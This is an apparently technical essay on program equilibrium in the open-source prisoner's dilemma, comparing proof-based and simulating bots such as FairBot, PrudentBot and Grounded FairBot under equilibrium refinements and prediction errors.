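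The hierarchy has to be infinite for this to work. If it had a highest level, a program could defect against that level and no higher level would copy the defection. In the five-program library, the highest level is TitForTatBot. FairBot cooperates with TitForTatBot even though it would lose nothing by defecting, which is why FairBot needs slips to TitForTatBot to be half as likely as slips to CooperateBot and not just a third.

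Oesterheld remarked that the scheme resembles Grounded FairBot, and a calculation supports this. Suppose the opponent chooses level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the probability that a Grounded FairBot's chain of simulations has n steps before it stops. Each level is then 1 − ε times as likely as the one below, so cooperation is worthwhile if ε is at most two thirds. Grounded FairBot has the same limit, because DefectBot earns 3ε against it, which exceeds the cooperative payoff of 2 only if ε is above two thirds.

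PrudentBot does badly against the hierarchy as a whole. It gets 3 from CooperateBot, but every higher program defects against it because the defection at the bottom is copied all the way up. FairBot gets 2 from every level, so it does better than PrudentBot as long as the higher levels together are at least half as likely as CooperateBot.

Neither speaker thought this settled the matter. Filan objected that people do submit dumb programs to real tournaments, and that one would like to exploit them. Oesterheld agreed that a tournament entrant should mostly try to exploit them. He imagined that perhaps 30% of entries would do nothing useful, while very few would belong to a sophisticated hierarchy. He would be more careful with a CooperateBot written by someone who had published on program equilibrium, since such an author is more likely to have a hidden motive. By contrast, a rock with the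 word "cooperate" on it gives no reason to suspect a simulation.

Oesterheld's argument is about opponents who choose their programs deliberately. The arithmetic also applies to slips, because the best reply doesn't depend on why the opponent submitted a program. But the argument seems weaker for slips. It is easy to imagine someone accidentally submitting a half-finished program that ignores its input and returns C, and harder to imagine someone accidentally submitting a working program that tests how opponents treat CooperateBot. If slips are mostly of the first kind, Selten's test supports PrudentBot.

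### Eight programs

These small libraries may look chosen to make a point. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every pairing in a library of eight programs, using the same payoffs, and they chose it for other purposes. It contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limited proof length. The other four are:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| DBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates |
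| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a helper program that copies its opponent |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates |

The next table gives the payoffs that follow from their results. The headings omit "Bot", and asterisks mark pairings whose outcome is not fully known.

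| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | D | O | E | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
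| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Most entries follow directly from the rules. For example, OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But OBot defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. TitForTatBot therefore gets −1 and OBot gets 3.

The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's text produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about one of them into an equally long proof about the other, so the two must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

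The asterisks arise because DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot only if DupocBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot does defect, but only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove, within its length limit, that a search of that same length fails. Whether such a short proof exists is an open question in logic. By convention, the paper assumes that it doesn't, so DupocBot defects and gets 3.

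The library has two pure equilibria, mutual DefectBot and mutual DupocBot, and both are trembling-hand perfect. No other program or mixture dominates DupocBot, because only DupocBot gets 3 from CupodBot. A mixture that dominates DefectBot would have to get 3 from CooperateBot, which only DefectBot, DBot and EBot do. But DBot loses 1 against DefectBot, and EBot loses 1 against TitForTatBot, where DefectBot gets 0. Any mixture that includes either of them therefore does worse than DefectBot against at least one program.

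TitForTatBot, by contrast, is weakly dominated. DupocBot does better by 1 against OBot and against CupodBot, and equally well against everything else.

Mutual DefectBot again survives only under a favorable pattern of slips, such as one where most go to CooperateBot, a few to OBot and far fewer to the rest. It does not survive if a player who intends DefectBot slips to each of the other seven programs with the same small probability s, because DefectBot then earns 6s against that player while DupocBot earns 15s, the most of any program.

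Mutual DupocBot remains an equilibrium when all slips are equally likely, but not under every pattern of slips. OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot among the programs in the library, so if a player who slips almost always plays OBot, CooperateBot becomes a better reply than DupocBot.

When mixed strategies are allowed, Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can construct all the others. By the dominance test, 8 of them are perfect. The 13 that fail include every equilibrium that uses TitForTatBot. They also include the only partially cooperative one, in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6, for an expected payoff of 1.5. A different mixture weakly dominates this one: CooperateBot with probability 5/12, OBot with 3/12, and DefectBot and DupocBot with 2/12 each. It earns the same against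 CooperateBot, OBot, EBot and CupodBot, and more against the other four programs.

In one of the 8 equilibria that pass, both players submit CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third of the time. The test rejected the equivalent mixture of CooperateBot and FairBot in the three-program library. The mixture with CooperateBot passes now because of OBot, since CooperateBot is the only program that gets anything from OBot.

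Some of these results also depend on whether the short proofs exist, which is an open question in logic. If they do, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot, and its payoff against each drops from 3 to 2. TitForTatBot still gets 3 against both, so DupocBot no longer dominates it, and some equilibria that mix DupocBot and TitForTatBot become perfect. The two pure equilibria remain perfect.

PrudentBot is affected more seriously. Duclaux and colleagues built a version whose two proof searches share the same length limit and the same axioms, whereas the original's searches use different axioms. Under their usual convention, this version defects against DupocBot and against itself. In a library with CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, it earns the same as DefectBot, so it doesn't dominate DupocBot, and mutual DupocBot passes. If the short proofs exist, this version cooperates with both DupocBot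 and itself, and it eliminates DupocBot just as PrudentBot eliminated FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues kept their library small partly because adding strictly dominated programs, which do worse than some alternative against every opponent, leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged. But adding them can change which equilibria are perfect. Mutual DefectBot was not perfect in the library of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Suppose we add a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot and DefectBot. It is strictly dominated, because a coin flip between PrudentBot and DefectBot earns more against every opponent. But DefectBot gets 3 against it, while PrudentBot gets 0. If slips to the new program are at least two thirds as likely as slips to FairBot and PrudentBot together, DefectBot is a best reply again and mutual DefectBot is perfect.

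So it matters which programs players might submit by mistake, and how often, even if they would never choose those programs deliberately. Selten's definition specifies neither, whereas proper equilibrium at least requires mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more to be far rarer than those that reduce it less.

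## Do stricter tests remove mutual defection or favour exact-match programs?

Mutual defection is trembling-hand perfect if at least one pattern of vanishing slips supports it, however odd that pattern is. Stricter tests remove mutual defection from many libraries, but the strictest also favour CliqueBot, an exact-match program, over FairBot.

### Four stricter tests

Myerson (1978) proposed proper equilibrium in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. It is based on the idea that players take more care to avoid mistakes that reduce their payoff more. For a small positive number κ, a pair of strategies is κ-proper if each player gives every program positive probability and submits a program at most κ times as often as any program with a higher payoff against the opponent's strategy. A proper equilibrium is a limit of κ-proper pairs as κ shrinks to zero. Every finite game has at least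 one proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

Strict perfection comes from Okada (1981), *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*, and is meant to avoid having to know which mistakes are likely. It requires nearby equilibria under every way of shrinking the minimum probabilities to zero, whereas Selten's test requires them under at least one. A pure equilibrium passes Okada's test if its programs remain best replies under every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes.

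In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does worse. Van Damme points out that such equilibria are always pure and that some games have none.

A program is evolutionarily stable if a population that all uses it can resist a few newcomers. Formally, a program p is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative x, either p earns more than x against p, or the two earn the same against p and p earns more than x against x. If the second comparison can also be a tie, p is only neutrally stable. The idea comes from biology, but van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, notes that one can formally treat it as another refinement.

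A strict equilibrium between two copies of a program passes all the other tests. Each copy gets a strictly higher payoff against the other than any alternative program would, and if the library is finite, small enough errors of any kind cannot eliminate that advantage.

### Why mutual defection is not proper

Suppose a finite library contains only deterministic programs, and one of them, such as FairBot, is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself. Then no pure equilibrium in which both players defect is proper.

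To see why, let p and q be the two programs in such an equilibrium. Each player gets 0.

1. Both p and q defect against every program in the library. If q cooperated with some program x, the first player could submit x and get at least 2.
2. F defects against q, because q defects against F and F is unexploitable. A first player who submits F by mistake therefore still gets 0. A slip to any program that cooperates with q costs 1.
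3. Let f be the probability that the first player slips to F, and let c be the combined probability of slips to programs that cooperate with q. Properness makes each of these costly slips at most κ times as likely as the slip to F. If there are n such programs, c is at most nκf.
4. Now compare q with F from the second player's side. Since q always defects, it earns 3 from programs that cooperate with it and 0 from the rest, or 3c in total. F earns 2 from its own copy and never less than 0 from anything else, so it earns at least 2f.

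F is therefore ahead of q by at least

2f − 3c ≥ f(2 − 3nκ),

which is positive once κ is small. Properness then requires the second player to submit q far less often than F, although q was supposed to be the equilibrium choice. So the equilibrium is not proper.

In the library of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, mutual DefectBot was trembling-hand perfect only because slips to CooperateBot could be at least twice as common as slips to FairBot. Properness requires slips to CooperateBot to be rarer than slips to FairBot. If κ is 1% and players slip to FairBot 1% of the time, they slip to CooperateBot at most 0.01% of the time. DefectBot then earns at most 0.0003, while FairBot earns at least 0.02.

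The proof also covers the contrived programs that made every pure equilibrium trembling-hand perfect. LoyalTo_DefectBot cooperates only with DefectBot, so slips to it made mutual defection trembling-hand perfect. But cooperating with DefectBot lowers a player's payoff by 1, so properness makes those slips negligible too. This holds for any finite library, however many such programs it contains.

F can be CliqueBot instead of FairBot. CliqueBot is also unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, so its presence is enough to make mutual defection fail.

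The programs must be deterministic. Suppose a program Q defects against itself and FairBot but cooperates one time in ten with another program, X. X cooperates three times in ten with Q and with itself, and defects against FairBot.

| | Q | FairBot | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

X gets 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0 against Q, so a player who slips from Q to X loses nothing. Q cooperates with X just often enough to offset what X loses by sometimes cooperating. If slips to X are far more common than slips to FairBot, Q earns the most, X comes second and FairBot comes last. This ranking matches the assumed slip frequencies, so mutual Q is proper.

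A bigger worry is that real mistakes may not follow Myerson's pattern. A player who hesitates between programs, and checks more carefully when more is at stake, might roughly fit it, but someone who attaches the wrong file probably doesn't. A half-finished CooperateBot still seems easier to submit by accident than a working FairBot, although it lowers the player's payoff more. Enough such accidents would make DefectBot the better reply again.

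### FairBot against PrudentBot

Properness can also favour mutual FairBot over mutual PrudentBot, depending on which programs are in the library. In the library of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, properness changes nothing, because mutual PrudentBot is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. When we added TitForTatBot, which treats its opponent as the opponent treats CooperateBot, mutual FairBot and mutual PrudentBot were both trembling-hand perfect, but only mutual FairBot was proper.

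TitForTatBot weakly dominates CooperateBot in that library. The two earn the same against CooperateBot, FairBot and TitForTatBot, but TitForTatBot earns 1 more against DefectBot and against PrudentBot. CooperateBot therefore does strictly worse when every program has some probability, and properness makes slips to it far rarer than slips to TitForTatBot. FairBot earns 2 more than PrudentBot against TitForTatBot and only 1 less against CooperateBot, so FairBot does better overall, which rules out PrudentBot. The other three programs are already ruled out because they are weakly dominated. Some proper equilibrium must exist, and mutual FairBot is the only candidate left, so it is proper.

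A player has a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot if the opponent would lose less by mistakenly choosing a program that rewards such cooperation than by mistakenly choosing CooperateBot. This supports generosity, but the argument depends on having TitForTatBot in the library, even though no player would choose it in a proper equilibrium.

No equilibrium of this library is strictly perfect, because PrudentBot is the unique best choice under some patterns of small slips and FairBot is under others. In the three-program library, however, mutual FairBot is strictly perfect and mutual DefectBot is not.

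The eight-program library of Duclaux and colleagues has two pure equilibria, mutual DefectBot and mutual DupocBot. Mutual DefectBot is not proper, because DupocBot is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. Mutual DupocBot is proper under their usual assumption about short proofs, but only for a narrow range of slips. CooperateBot earns 2 more than DupocBot against OBot and 1 less against DefectBot, so DupocBot does better only if slips to DefectBot are more than twice as common as slips to OBot. By our calculation, properness then requires slips to DefectBot to be about three times as common as slips to OBot, and slips to CooperateBot about three times as common as slips to TitForTatBot. The definition lets us choose slips with those ratios, but there is no obvious reason why actual mistakes would have them.

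### When generosity protects defection

The proof that mutual defection fails requires a program that loses nothing against a defector. Grounded FairBot does lose something, because it cooperates with probability ε without examining its opponent. Suppose it is the only conditional cooperator in the library and ε = 5%.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 |
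| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Grounded FairBot | 2 | −0.05 | 2 |

Against DefectBot, CooperateBot loses 1, Grounded FairBot loses 0.05, and DefectBot gets 0. Every deviation from mutual DefectBot makes the deviator worse off, so mutual DefectBot is a strict equilibrium and passes every test in this section.

Mutual Grounded FairBot is not a strict equilibrium, because CooperateBot also gets 2 against Grounded FairBot. The equilibrium is still trembling-hand perfect, proper and strictly perfect, since Grounded FairBot does better than CooperateBot whenever the opponent might submit DefectBot. But anyone who accepted only strict equilibria would keep mutual defection and reject mutual cooperation.

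The small amount of generosity that lets two Grounded FairBots stop simulating each other is what protects defection here. It does not protect it very well. If a player who intends DefectBot slips to Grounded FairBot with probability g, and never to CooperateBot, DefectBot is the better reply only while

3εg ≥ 2g − ε(1 − g), or g ≤ ε / (2 − 2ε).

Grounded FairBot becomes the better reply once g exceeds about 2.6% when ε = 5%, or about 0.5% when ε = 1%. The formal tests do not measure how narrow this margin is. They let the slips shrink to zero while ε stays fixed, and under properness a slip that loses 0.05 is as negligible as one that loses 1.

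Adding either FairBot or CliqueBot to the library makes mutual defection fail again. Each gets 0 against DefectBot, so a player who slips from DefectBot to either program loses nothing, and each gets 2 against a copy of itself.

### Why strictness favours CliqueBot

Suppose that both players submit the same deterministic program p, which cooperates with its own copy, so each player gets 2. This equilibrium is strict if and only if p defects against every other program in the library. If p cooperates with some other program x, a player who switches from p to x gets 2 if x cooperates with p and 3 if it defects, so the player loses nothing by switching. If p defects against every other program, a player who switches gets at most 0.

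A program is in a strict cooperative equilibrium with itself exactly when it behaves like CliqueBot towards the rest of the library. CliqueBot always meets this condition. PrudentBot meets it when the only other programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot, but not once we add FairBot or a copy of PrudentBot with an extra space in its code.

FairBot fails because it cooperates with CooperateBot. It is also only neutrally stable, not evolutionarily stable, because FairBot and CooperateBot each get 2 against both programs. A reformatted copy of FairBot, which behaves identically, ties with it in the same way. LoyalTo_FairBot does not. It gets 2 against FairBot, but it does worse than FairBot against copies of itself, because two copies defect against each other while FairBot gets 2 from each.

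In 2013, Patrick LaVictoire announced the work of Barasz and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there argued that equilibria between FairBots, and even between PrudentBots, are unstable, while equilibria between CliqueBots are stable and give equally high payoffs. Another participant asked what kind of uncertainty could break cooperation between two FairBots but not between two CliqueBots, and, if the answer involved an amended CliqueBot, why FairBot could not be amended in the same way.

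The commenter replied that, on the contrary, FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate too much. The commenter calls an equilibrium stable if, after one player shifts a little probability to another strategy, the other player still has no better strategy and the player who shifted is strictly worse off. For pure equilibria in a finite library, this is equivalent to strictness. If one player submits CliqueBot with slightly less than certainty, the other player's best reply is still CliqueBot, and the first player is worse off. A player who shifts from FairBot to CooperateBot loses nothing, so CooperateBots could accumulate in a population until defectors can succeed by exploiting them.

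A tiny penalty for program length has a similar effect. CooperateBot is shorter than FairBot and gets the same payoff of 2 against it, so a player would switch to reduce the penalty, and mutual FairBot would no longer even be a Nash equilibrium. Mutual PrudentBot has the same problem, since FairBot is shorter and also gets 2 against PrudentBot. Mutual CliqueBot survives because switching to a shorter program would lose the payoff of 2, which outweighs any reduction in the penalty.

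The argument is correct about incentives, but narrow. LaVictoire had criticised CliqueBot's fragility in the announcement, but under the commenter's definition that fragility is not a weakness. It even counts in CliqueBot's favour, since the equilibrium is strict only because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even by an extra space. To make FairBot strict, we would have to make it defect against reformatted copies of itself.

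Another commenter defended PrudentBot with an argument that none of these tests covers. If many intelligent agents will read the source code, the commenter argued, it makes sense to submit a simplified program that errs on the side of cooperation, so that others who want to cooperate can do so more easily.

FairBot's lack of strictness also matters less than it may seem. Suppose that an opponent submits FairBot with probability 1 − m and anything at all with probability m. Any program that FairBot defects against gets at most 0 from FairBot and at most 3 from the rest, so it expects at most 3m. FairBot itself expects at least 2(1 − m), since it never gets less than 0. Switching to such a program cannot pay as long as

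2(1 − m) ≥ 3m, or m ≤ 0.4.

Replacing FairBot with CliqueBot in this calculation also gives 40%. The two are equally secure against deviations that their partner would punish. They differ only when a player deviates to a program that the partner still cooperates with. FairBot cooperates with many other programs, while CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. If one of two FairBot players switches to another program that FairBot cooperates with, and that program cooperates in return, the other player still gets 2.

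Strictness treats all these ties alike, although they have different consequences. The tie with a reformatted copy is harmless because the copy also defects against DefectBot. The tie with CooperateBot is harmless in the match itself, but DefectBot can later exploit CooperateBot. None of the four tests distinguishes these two kinds of tie, as a useful test of program equilibria would have to.

More generally, passing a refinement's test is only limited evidence in favour of an equilibrium. In his foreword to Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995), Ken Binmore recalled that game theorists proposed so many refinements that one or another could justify almost any Nash equilibrium.

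### Cliques that accept more than one text

One compromise, which the 2013 commenter also suggested, is a CliqueBot that recognises programs with different text as partners if they are similar enough to guarantee that they function in the same way. Switching between members of such a clique would make no difference, but anyone who left it would lose the full benefit of cooperation.

Each member of the clique cooperates with all members and defects against everyone else. Any pair of members is then an equilibrium that gives each player 2, while an outsider gets at most 0, so the clique as a whole resists outsiders just as CliqueBot does. No single pair is a strict equilibrium, because a player can switch to another member and still get 2. Weibull covers tests for the stability of whole sets of strategies, which seem better suited to programs than tests of one text at a time.

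It is difficult to choose what counts as similar. The simplest rule is to remove spaces and comments before comparing programs, which handles accidental formatting differences but not versions in different programming languages. The players also have to agree on the rule. If one program removes only spaces and the other removes spaces and comments, they contain different code, so neither recognises the other. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that cooperation between CliqueBots requires coordination beyond the exchange of source code. A looser rule requires less coordination, but still some.

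Comparing behaviour instead of text would be more ambitious. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, though a program could search for a proof that they do. One participant in the discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues pointed out that two programs can then be the same in many senses. Their code can be identical, or ordinary arithmetic can be enough to prove that they behave identically against some class of opponents, or the proof may need stronger axioms. Even such a proof may not be enough, because an opponent could punish one exact text but not equivalent programs.

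Another possible rule is to cooperate if one can prove that the opponent will make the same move. A short argument in the same discussion shows that this rule produces FairBot, although it sounds like a condition for membership of a clique. If the program can prove that its opponent cooperates, then proving that the moves match is the same as proving that it cooperates itself. So it cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it does. Conversely, if the program cooperates, it has found a proof that the moves match. From that it can prove its own cooperation, and therefore its opponent's. It thus cooperates exactly when FairBot does, including with CooperateBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that several different-looking definitions are equivalent in this way, including a cooperation condition due to James Payor.

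A clique could also consist of all programs that begin with the same few lines:

```
WrappedBot(X):
    if X begins with these same lines: return C
    else: run the code that follows
```

Any two programs of this kind cooperate whatever the rest of their code does, so their programmers only have to agree on the opening lines. But the rest of the code determines how each member treats outsiders, and the opening lines don't check it. A member whose remaining code is CooperateBot does as well within the clique as one whose remaining code is DefectBot. If members of the first kind make up more than two thirds of the clique and the others defect against outsiders, a DefectBot without the opening lines gets more than 2 on average, and members do better by leaving. To prevent this, the membership rule must also cover how a program treats outsiders, which means excluding some programs that would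 have cooperated.

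## What happens when a simulating program mispredicts its opponent?

A program that simulates its opponent doesn't have to decide which program texts count as equivalent, because it responds only to the simulated move, but it does need that move to be correct. Grounded FairBot gets its prediction from a chain of simulations, and a mistake anywhere in the chain can change its final move. Rare mistakes can therefore cause frequent defection, and they also give each player a reason to switch to CooperateBot.

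### How the chain of simulations ends

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit Grounded FairBot. As before, each run stops with probability ε and returns C, and the earlier runs in the chain then copy that C. Alice's and Bob's programs build separate chains, which usually differ in length but both end in C.

The probability that none of the first n runs ends the chain is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain halts with probability 1. Chains can be arbitrarily long, but very long ones are rare. If ε is 10%, about one chain in 200 needs more than 50 runs and about one in 38,000 needs more than 100. The average chain has 1/ε runs, including the real one, so it has (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 9 if ε is 10% and 99 if ε is 1%.

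The chain of simulations still halts if only one of the two programs sometimes cooperates without simulating the other. If Alice's program does this with probability ε = 10% and Bob's always simulates, only every second run can stop the chain. A chain that starts with Alice's program then takes 19 runs on average, compared with 10 if both programs have an ε of 10%.

### Why two Grounded FairBots are in equilibrium

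Suppose that Alice keeps Grounded FairBot and Bob submits some other program X, which cooperates with Grounded FairBot with probability p. Alice's program runs X on the same input that X receives in the real game, so the simulated X also cooperates with probability p. Alice's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and Bob expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

The payoffs are what Cooper and colleagues call additively separable, meaning each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's. The calculation therefore needs only each program's probability of cooperating, whether or not the two tend to cooperate in the same matches.

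If ε is below 2/3, Bob's payoff rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 when his program always cooperates with Grounded FairBot. Grounded FairBot does, so it is a best reply to itself. If ε is above 2/3, Bob does better with DefectBot, which earns 3ε. At exactly 2/3, every program earns 2.

Oesterheld proved that the program forms an equilibrium with itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* states that players who choose different values of ε are in equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is positive. That paper's payoffs are all higher by 1, which does not affect the comparisons.

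### How mistakes build up

Suppose that each time a program copies the result of a simulation, it gets the wrong move with probability η. This is the prediction slip described earlier, and here it can happen in simulated runs as well as the real one.

Let d be the probability that a run ends in D when two Grounded FairBots meet. A run can end in D only if it simulates, which has probability 1 − ε. It then returns D if the simulation ended in D and the copy was right, or if the simulation ended in C and the copy was wrong. So

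d = (1 − ε)[(1 − η)d + η(1 − d)],

and solving for d gives

d = η(1 − ε) / (ε + 2η(1 − ε)).

The table shows the results when one copy in a hundred is wrong.

| ε | Copying steps per chain, on average | Probability of defecting | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.98 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.6% | 1.85 |
| 5% | 19 | 13.8% | 1.72 |
| 1% | 99 | 33.2% | 1.34 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47.6% | 1.05 |

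Every chain starts from a C at the bottom, and each mistake reverses the move being passed up, so Alice's program defects if the number of mistakes is odd. A short chain usually has no mistakes, and the probability of defecting is roughly η times the number of steps. A very long chain has many mistakes, and an odd number is about as likely as an even one, so the real move is close to a coin flip.

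Without errors, there would be a good case for a very small ε, since Grounded FairBot loses ε on average to DefectBot. With errors, a small ε lowers the average payoff. Suppose one opponent in ten submits DefectBot and the others all submit Grounded FairBot with the same ε. If η is 1%, a Grounded FairBot player's average payoff peaks at 1.73, when ε is about 41%. It is 1.65 when ε is 10%, and only 1.20 when ε is 1%. Even if half of all opponents submit DefectBot, the best ε is about 12%.

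### Running out of time

Time limits are a likely source of such mistakes. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if the simulation has not finished. BudgetBot isn't designed to exploit anyone, but it defects against Grounded FairBot whenever the simulation takes too long.

A timeout can turn C into D but never D into C, so later mistakes do not cancel earlier ones. If each copying step turns C into D with probability η and there are no other errors, the formula becomes

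d = η(1 − ε) / (ε + η(1 − ε)).

With η = 1%, programs defect 8.3% of the time if ε is 10% and about half the time if ε is 1%. As ε shrinks to zero, the defection rate approaches 100%.

In practice, timeouts are not equally likely at every step. Suppose that each Grounded FairBot allows 50 nested simulations and defects if the chain needs more. The real program always reaches its limit first, because it started counting before the programs it simulates. It therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)⁵¹, which is 0.5% if ε is 10% and 60% if ε is 1%. A player who submits CooperateBot against it gets the full payoff of 2, because the simulation of CooperateBot ends immediately.

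### Why the order of the limits matters

The formula shows that two Grounded FairBots can defect often even when ε and η are both very small. If we hold ε fixed and let η shrink to zero, d goes to zero and the programs always cooperate in the limit, but if we hold η fixed and let ε shrink to zero, d goes to one half.

If ε and the error rate η shrink together, the outcome depends on their ratio. When ε is k times η, d approaches 1/(k + 2) as both get smaller. In this limit, the programs defect a third of the time if ε equals η, about 8% of the time if ε is ten times η, and 1% of the time if it is 98 times η. A programmer who wants reliable cooperation must therefore make ε large compared with η, however small η is.

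If both numbers are exactly zero, the equation for d reduces to d = d, which every probability satisfies. *Pavlov Generalizes* notes that without ε, two copies of NicerBot, a close relative of Grounded FairBot, could likewise settle on any probability of cooperation. A little unconditional cooperation selects full cooperation, while a little error selects the coin flip.

Adapting Selten's test to prediction slips means taking η to zero while holding ε fixed, which is the most favorable case for Grounded FairBot. But a programmer whose computer makes mistakes faces a given η and has to choose ε.

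### Errors also break the equilibrium

Even if errors are too rare to do much damage, Grounded FairBot is no longer a best reply to itself. Suppose again that Bob's program cooperates with Grounded FairBot with probability p. Alice's program now perceives cooperation with probability η + (1 − 2η)p, so Bob expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)(η + (1 − 2η)p)] − p.

This rises with p if (1 − ε)(1 − 2η) is greater than 1/3. Bob's best reply is then to always cooperate. CooperateBot does this, but Grounded FairBot no longer does because it makes copying mistakes. A mistaken defection saves Bob 1, but the same mistakes occur when Alice's program simulates Bob's, and he loses 3 each time her program defects in response.

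The next table gives the payoffs from three replies to Grounded FairBot when η is 1%.

| ε | CooperateBot | Grounded FairBot with the same ε | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.973 | 1.847 | 0.327 |
| 50% | 1.985 | 1.980 | 1.515 |
| 66% | 1.990 | 1.990 | 1.990 |
| 80% | 1.994 | 1.995 | 2.406 |

With an ε of 10%, Bob gains about 0.13 by switching to CooperateBot. With an ε of 80%, he would switch to DefectBot. Two Grounded FairBots are in equilibrium only in between, where

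(1 − ε)(1 − 2η) = 1/3.

For η = 1%, this gives an ε of about 66%. Each program then cooperates 99.5% of the time, and Bob earns 1.99 whether he submits Grounded FairBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot or any other program. Letting the players choose different values of ε adds no equilibria. A Grounded FairBot that makes mistakes sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so it can be a best reply only if its player is indifferent between the two. This requires the opponent's ε to equal this value exactly.

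Within the family of programs that copy their opponent, errors select the most generous program that still deters defection. Without errors, any probability ε of unconditional cooperation from just above zero to 2/3 gives an equilibrium, but with errors only one value does, and it approaches 2/3 as errors become rarer. Oesterheld introduced unconditional cooperation to stop the chain of simulations, but here it also serves as forgiveness, as in generous tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games.

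This is weak support for generosity, however, because it relies entirely on indifference. Bob could switch to DefectBot and still get 1.99, but Alice's payoff would fall from 1.99 to −0.66. A slightly lower ε would deter him, but then both players would prefer CooperateBot to their own program. If either switched to CooperateBot, the other would prefer DefectBot.

Suppose the players cannot adjust ε and must choose among CooperateBot, DefectBot and Grounded FairBot, with ε = 10% and η = 1%. Mutual DefectBot is still a strict equilibrium. Mutual Grounded FairBot is no longer an equilibrium, but there is a mostly cooperative equilibrium in mixed strategies. In it, each player submits CooperateBot 57% of the time, Grounded FairBot 38% and DefectBot 5%, and each program earns 1.85.

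As η shrinks to zero, DefectBot drops out of this mixture, which approaches 63% CooperateBot and 37% Grounded FairBot. A player using this mixture cooperates unconditionally two thirds of the time, counting both CooperateBot and the cases where Grounded FairBot cooperates without simulating its opponent. So the players reach the same rate of unconditional cooperation as before, but by choosing among programs instead of adjusting ε.

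Submission slips can rescue mutual Grounded FairBot itself. In the same library without copying errors, it passed even the strict form of Selten's test, because it does better than CooperateBot whenever the opponent might submit DefectBot by accident. The two kinds of slip therefore work against each other. Suppose that the opponent intends Grounded FairBot but submits DefectBot with probability μ. When all slips are rare, Grounded FairBot does better than CooperateBot only if

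μ > (2/ε − 3)η.

Accidental DefectBots must be at least 17 times as common as copying errors if ε is 10%, and 197 times as common if ε is 1%. For η = 1% and ε = 10%, the exact threshold for μ is about 12%, which is too high to count as a tremble. A refinement of program equilibrium would therefore have to specify how common mispredictions are relative to mistaken submissions, and which programs players submit by mistake.

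### Mistakes in the real run only

All this damage comes from mistakes inside the simulations. An execution error that reverses only the final move, with probability δ, does not spread, and it lowers each player's expected payoff by only 2δ, regardless of ε.

The equilibrium also survives. The slip affects every program's final move in the same way, and it multiplies the payoff differences between programs by 1 − 2δ, which shrinks them slightly but doesn't change how the programs rank. Cooperation is still the best reply when ε is below 2/3, and DefectBot is when ε is above 2/3.

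### Can the program avoid or correct its mistakes?

A program can guard against mispredictions by running its opponent three times and following the majority. If the errors are independent, this reduces the probability of misreading a settled move from 1% to about 0.03%. But every simulated program would also run its own opponent three times. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that a Grounded FairBot with n opponents to simulate starts n(1 − ε) further calls on average, and that the calls multiply if this number is greater than 1. The same is true of simulating one opponent n times. With three simulations, the calls multiply and the program might never halt whenever ε is below 2/3, which is exactly the range where Grounded FairBot deters defection.

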